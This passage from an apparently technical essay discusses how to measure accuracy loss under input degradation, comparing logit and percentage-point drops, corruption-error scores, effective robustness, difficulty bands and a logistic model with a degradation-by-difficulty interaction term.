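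The same loss in logits can lower accuracy by very different amounts, depending on how much the questions vary in difficulty. In an extreme, invented example, a model with an 83 percent chance on every question drops to 52 percent accuracy when it loses 1.5 logits. If its chance is instead nearly 100 percent on 83 percent of the questions and nearly zero on the rest (logits of 6 and −6), the same loss lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

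### Drops, shares and corruption errors

Most studies of degradation report either the accuracy drop or retained accuracy:

retained accuracy = degraded accuracy / clean accuracy

Comparing accuracy drops across tests assumes that losing a point from 95 percent means the same as losing a point from 50 percent. If retained accuracy is compared instead, the assumption is that degradation removes the same share of correct answers on easy and hard items. Neither assumption holds in the example, because easy items keep 86 percent of their accuracy and medium items keep 36 percent.

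Some papers instead report the share of accuracy lost, 1 − retained accuracy, as Rehman and Shafique do in their index. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, use the same formula to measure the robustness of language models in mathematics. They trained a model to rewrite competition problems into harder ones, and accuracy fell by 21.7 percent on average. Unlike blur or typing errors, these rewrites are meant to make the problems harder. A model can therefore do worse because it is fragile or because the problems exceed its ability, and the cause cannot be identified from the formula alone.

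For corrupted photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced two scores that compare a classifier with AlexNet. For each kind of corruption, they add up error rates over the five severities:

corruption error = sum of the classifier's errors / sum of AlexNet's errors

relative corruption error = sum of the classifier's increases in error / sum of AlexNet's increases in error

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's error rate on corrupted photographs divided by AlexNet's, averaged over all 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. The relative mCE is calculated the same way, but uses the increase in error rate from clean photographs to each severity of corruption. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for how much harm each corruption does, but not for how difficult each photograph is.

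The two scores can rank networks in opposite orders. ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet, has a clean error rate of 23.9 percent, compared with AlexNet's 43.5. Its mCE is 76.7, so it makes about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs. Its relative mCE is 105.0, so it loses slightly more percentage points of accuracy than AlexNet when the photographs are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had "barely changed" between the two networks, and noted that it may even have declined, judging by relative mCE.

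A simple calculation supports the first reading. Suppose all photographs are equally hard and corruption lowers both networks' accuracy by 1.5 logits. AlexNet's accuracy would then fall from 56.5 to 22.5 percent and ResNet-50's from 76.1 to 41.5 percent. ResNet-50's corruption error would be 75 and its relative corruption error 102, close to the published figures. The match may be partly luck, since real photographs vary in difficulty and the published scores average 75 conditions. But we would expect a relative mCE slightly above 100 from two networks that lose the same amount in logits.

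Comparisons between networks with similar clean accuracy are more informative. ResNeXt-50 has almost the same clean error as ResNet-50 (22.9 percent) but a relative mCE of 88.6, so clean error explains little of its advantage. DenseNet-121 does worse than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6 percent error) but better on corrupted ones (mCE of 73.4). This reversal is hard to attribute to the scale, although the mCE averages ratios, so the order may not reverse for every corruption.

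### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, try to remove the influence of clean accuracy. They give the example of one classifier that falls from 80 to 75 percent when the test images change and another that falls from 90 to 76. The second is still more accurate on the changed images, but they want to call the first more robust. Their score, effective robustness, is how far a classifier exceeds the accuracy that its clean accuracy predicts:

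effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − β(clean accuracy)

The prediction β comes from a straight line fitted to the results of 78 ordinary classifiers, with clean accuracy on one axis and accuracy on the changed images on the other, both in logits. If that line corresponded to a loss of half a logit (an invented figure), a classifier with 80 percent clean accuracy would be predicted to reach 70.8 percent on the changed images, and one with 90 percent to reach 84.5. If they actually reached 75 and 76 percent, their effective robustness, which is actual accuracy minus predicted accuracy, would be +4.2 and −8.5 points.

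A classifier with high effective robustness can still be a bad choice. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately misleading changes to an image, gave networks an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on similar-looking video frames, but ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a training method changes accuracy on the altered images.

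Effective robustness accounts for the mix of easy and hard items better than a raw drop in accuracy does, because it compares a classifier with ordinary classifiers tested on the same clean and changed images. It still relies on the assumption that classifiers with equal accuracy on the clean images should do equally well on the changed ones. The result is also a single average in percentage points, so it can't show whether a gain came from easy or hard photographs.

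Clean accuracy often predicts accuracy on degraded images well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that a straight-line fit to clean accuracy explained 99 percent of the variation in accuracy on foggy versions of small photographs and 94 percent for changes in brightness. Random Gaussian noise was an exception, as was a set of tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. On those tissue images, models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent. The baseline β is not very informative when clean accuracy is such a poor predictor.

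Some evidence supports fitting the line to logits rather than raw accuracy. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), a straight line explained 98.1 percent of the variation on one test in raw accuracy and 99.8 percent in logits. The better fit does not prove that the logit is the natural scale. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) shows that a line with one bend, fitted to raw accuracy, does almost exactly as well as a straight line on the probit scale, which is closely related to the logit. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the trend stays curved on the probit scale when the training images contain misleading cues.

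### Accuracy as a curve over difficulty

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, studied benchmarks that researchers make harder by adding items that earlier models got wrong. A low score on such a benchmark could mean that the model is worse or that the items are harder. They separate these with one identity:

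average accuracy = sum over difficulty levels of (share of items at that level × accuracy at that level)

One study used three sets of small images and measured each image's difficulty by the average error of earlier models, divided into five bins. It then built harder sets, for example by combining a random sample with the hardest of the remaining images, and trained and tested two kinds of network on them. On CIFAR-10, a network trained and tested on the original mix scored 77.1 percent, and one trained and tested on the harder mix scored 69.1 percent. Nearly all of this 8-point drop came from the harder test, since the second network scored 76.7 percent on the original mix.

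The researchers also recovered this figure without running the second test. They weighted the network's accuracy in each bin by the original share of images in that bin and got 76.4 percent. The method works only if the images within each bin are of the same kind in both tests. When they balanced the categories among the hard images of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, the method predicted 78.8 percent for one network that scored 75.0.

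Researchers have recommended publishing the whole curve of accuracy against difficulty. Their curves showed that networks trained on harder mixes of images often did better on the hardest images and worse on easier ones, which the averages had hidden. The same method would work for degraded inputs, with one curve for clean items and one for each severity of degradation.

Recent work on language models uses item response theory to measure difficulty on a continuous scale. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted the Rasch model to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. For most of these benchmarks, they ran 12 models of widely varying ability up to 32 times on each question. They argue against measuring a question's difficulty by the share of models that fail it, because the ability of those models also matters.

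When the item difficulties in each of 25 benchmarks were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ten benchmarks differed from an even spread by an average distance of at least a tenth of the range. AIME 2024 and 2025, sets of 30 competition problems, each had five gaps that together covered about half of the range. If a model improved only on problems whose difficulty falls in those gaps, its score might not change. A loss from typing errors would also go unnoticed if it fell mainly in those gaps.

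*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also uses item response theory to estimate a model's ability, because plain accuracy treats all items equally. None of these three studies degraded the inputs, so they provide a way to measure difficulty but don't test whether degradation does more harm on hard items.

### What to measure and publish

The first requirement is a difficulty label that doesn't come from the model under test. The ImageNet-A test set, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for more accurate classifiers, each extra percentage point on the standard ImageNet test came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Selecting images this way produced a test that was hard mainly for one generation of networks.

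Difficulty labels can come from people, such as viewing times for photographs, or from other models. Question writers' own ratings are less reliable. According to NIST, the difficulty labels writers gave to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 models.

Difficulty labels from other models are easy to obtain but imprecise. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the precision of an item's estimated difficulty depends mainly on how many models answered it, and that number is often small. It proposes using the probability a model gives to each answer option, which carries more information than whether the answer was right or wrong. Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis with one model left out at a time and judged 12 models to be enough for stable estimates. This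 check can show that the labels don't depend heavily on any single model, but not that they suit a new model that differs from all 12.

Each item should be tested both clean and degraded, with a new clean run as the baseline. Pairing matters because an overall score can combine changes in opposite directions, as it did in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* for answers that were originally right and those that were originally wrong.

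Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, meet both requirements, although they added a misleading sentence rather than degrading the question. They gave four language models 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a claim that someone, such as a subject expert, had chosen a particular wrong option. They labeled each question's difficulty for a model using only the other three models' answers. On English questions that the other three had all answered correctly, a model switched from the right answer to the suggested one 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent on those that all three had missed.

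Part of this difference may come from counting only questions that a model had first answered correctly. On hard questions, a larger share of those correct answers are lucky guesses, which are easier to overturn. Ravikiran and Vohra also ran each question with a neutral filler sentence, but they did not report how often the filler led to the same switch, so the size of this effect is unknown. A degradation study can avoid the problem by keeping every question in each difficulty band, whether or not the model answered it correctly on clean input.

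A paper should report accuracy, and its drop in both percentage points and logits, for each difficulty band at each severity. The table below does this for the example above, plus a milder degradation that lowers accuracy by 0.5 logits.

| | Clean | Mild | Severe | Severe drop in points | Severe drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 95.3% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium items | 50.0% | 37.8% | 18.2% | 31.8 | 1.5 |

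The drop in percentage points measures how many extra errors a user can expect. The drop in logits shows whether the larger drop on medium items goes beyond what their lower starting accuracy would produce. Reporting the drop on both scales answers Loftus's objection. Reporting several severities also matters, because the interaction in percentage points can reverse as degradation gets worse. Saxena and colleagues add that an average over severities can hide serious failures at one of them.

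The table also needs a floor for each band. For multiple-choice text, the floor is usually the guessing rate. For questions about images, it is the model's accuracy without the image, since the model can answer some questions correctly even when the image is heavily blurred. This floor may be higher for easy questions than for hard ones. Logits should describe only the accuracy above the floor.

Finally, studies should test people on the same degraded items. Taori and colleagues chose test sets in which people had checked that every label was correct, so an ideal classifier should lose almost no accuracy. That reasoning doesn't apply to severe noise or blur, which can remove the information needed to answer. If people's accuracy on hard photographs falls from 90 to 20 percent, a similar fall in a classifier isn't evidence of a weakness specific to the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich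 called classifiers "decidedly subhuman" based on scores relative to AlexNet, and testing people on the same images would have checked that claim directly. Human accuracy isn't an upper limit, though, since the best classifiers now beat people on some distortions.

### A logistic model with an interaction term

Bands are easy to read, but they discard information about difficulty within each band and do not give a single estimate of the interaction. A logistic regression does. For one model answering item i at severity s, with p as the probability of a correct answer before lucky guesses, a suitable equation is

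ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·dᵢ − cₛ − eₛ·dᵢ + uᵢ + vᵢₛ

and for a question with a guessing floor g,

probability of a correct answer = g + (1 − g)·p.

Here dᵢ is the item's difficulty label, with 0 for a typical easy item. The number a is the logit for that easy item when the input is clean, and b is how much the logit falls for each unit of difficulty. Severity s lowers the easy item's logit by cₛ, and eₛ is the additional drop for each unit of difficulty. Both cₛ and eₛ are zero for clean inputs. Each severity has its own c and e because the step from level 1 to level 2 may not do as much damage as the step from level 2 to level 3.

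The interaction is eₛ, which is zero when degradation and difficulty are additive in logits and positive when they are over-additive. In the running example, let d be 0 for easy items and 1 for medium ones. Then a = 3, b = 3, c = 1.5 and e = 0 at the severe level. If e were 0.5, severe degradation would lower the log-odds of a correct answer on medium items by 2, and accuracy on them would fall to 11.9 percent instead of 18.2.

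The last two terms account for differences between items that the difficulty label does not capture. An item may be easier or harder than its label indicates (uᵢ), and degradation may do unusual damage to it (vᵢₛ), for example when a typing error changes the one word that matters. Without these terms, the analysis treats four answers to one question as answers to four separate questions and underestimates the uncertainty about e. To estimate vᵢₛ for a network that always gives the same answer to the same input, a researcher would need several random versions of the noise or several networks.

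Evaluators already use models of this kind for other purposes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits a logistic model with a separate baseline for each prompt, tests an interaction between two features of the test set-up, and reports odds ratios with 95 percent intervals. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes a Rasch model with added terms for influences such as rater strictness, and a term for the severity of degradation could be added in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute built HiBayES, a framework for evaluation data in which repeated answers are grouped by question and questions by subject area. Conventional analyses often ignore this grouping.

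Keller and colleagues also show that the margin of error is wider for accuracy on all similar questions than for accuracy on a fixed set. A claim that typing errors hurt language models more on hard problems is about problems in general, so it needs the wider margin.

A further test can find the individual items that degradation affects most. Researchers in educational testing use it to check whether a question becomes harder or easier relative to the others when its form changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to translated benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics problems, 48 percent of the items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, with an average shift of 1.14 logits. On the broad exam MMLU, 32 percent did, with an average shift of 1.50. The same test could compare clean and degraded versions of each item. To learn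 whether hard items shift more, a researcher would have to compare the shifts with difficulty labels from separate data, to avoid regression to the mean.

The value of e still depends on the logistic curve being roughly right. If hard items separate strong from weak models more sharply than easy ones, that alone can produce a positive e. Researchers can check for this on clean data by fitting an item response model that estimates this sharpness for each item. A paper should also give the interval for e and say how large an interaction could have gone undetected.

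### Cost, small bands and the need for one number

Running every item in every condition can require many evaluations. Saxena and colleagues needed 135 for each pairing of model and benchmark, so they sampled 20 percent of the questions, keeping the balance of question categories. Such a sample should also have a known balance of difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that an average score on part of a benchmark is often confounded with the difficulty of the questions in that part.

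Most of this practice adds little work. Sorting answers into bands and fitting a regression need no further model runs, and measuring the accuracy floor without images needs only one. Sun and colleagues have published difficulty estimates for their 25 benchmarks, and viewing times are available for thousands of photographs. The main new expense is testing people, which a study could limit to a few hundred items and two or three severities. With a fixed budget, testing a few degradations at three well-spaced severities would reveal more about difficulty than testing 133 settings with no difficulty labels.

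Small bands are a more serious problem, because many tests contain few hard items. In Ravikiran and Vohra's study, the plausible range was 13.9 to 41.7 percent for the hard English questions and 5.0 to 8.3 percent for the easy ones. The range for the hard questions is about as wide as 40 independent answers would give. In the running example, a mostly easy test of 500 items has only 50 medium ones. The medium items lose 18 points more than the easy ones, and the standard error of that difference is about 9 points if the answers are independent. With 250 easy and 250 medium items, the standard error is about 5 points.

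Researchers should therefore choose more hard items than a typical test contains and correct for this later by weighting. Even then, an evenly split test would need about 2,500 items to detect a small interaction, an e of 0.5, four times out of five under the same assumptions. Many published tests have a few hundred items, so researchers using them can report only that they can't tell whether an interaction of that size exists.

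New items can fill some gaps in difficulty. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions until their estimated difficulty was near a target, then had people check the rewrites. Adding three questions per benchmark shrank the three largest gaps by 33 percent on average. Three questions are far too few to measure an accuracy drop, but the same method expanded AMC 2023, a mathematics competition set, from 40 questions to 80.

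Many users want a single number for a leaderboard or a purchasing decision, and a paper can provide one if it states the mix of difficulty behind it. The weighting that Mehrbakhsh and colleagues used converts the results from one test into the score for any other mix. If scores drop by 13.5 points on easy items and 31.8 on medium ones, a company whose documents are 90 percent easy and 10 percent medium should expect a drop of 15.3 points, even if the researchers tested equal numbers of each. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the company knows the mix of its own documents and how closely its easy documents resemble the easy items in the test.

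When the mix of item difficulties is unknown, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues suggest reporting the area under the curve of accuracy against difficulty, which gives every part of the difficulty scale equal weight. Sun and colleagues defend an even spread of difficulties as the default for comparing two models, because it favours no region of difficulty. Both choices depend on how the researcher builds the scale. Difficulties spread evenly in logits are not spread evenly in failure rates, and one extremely hard item can stretch the range and change the weight of all the others.

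If the interaction term is close to zero and its interval is narrow, the loss in logits is a better single number to report, because it doesn't change with the mix of items. The loss would be 1.5 on both tests in the example. If the interaction is large, no single number describes the model's robustness, and the user needs at least one figure for easy items and another for hard ones.
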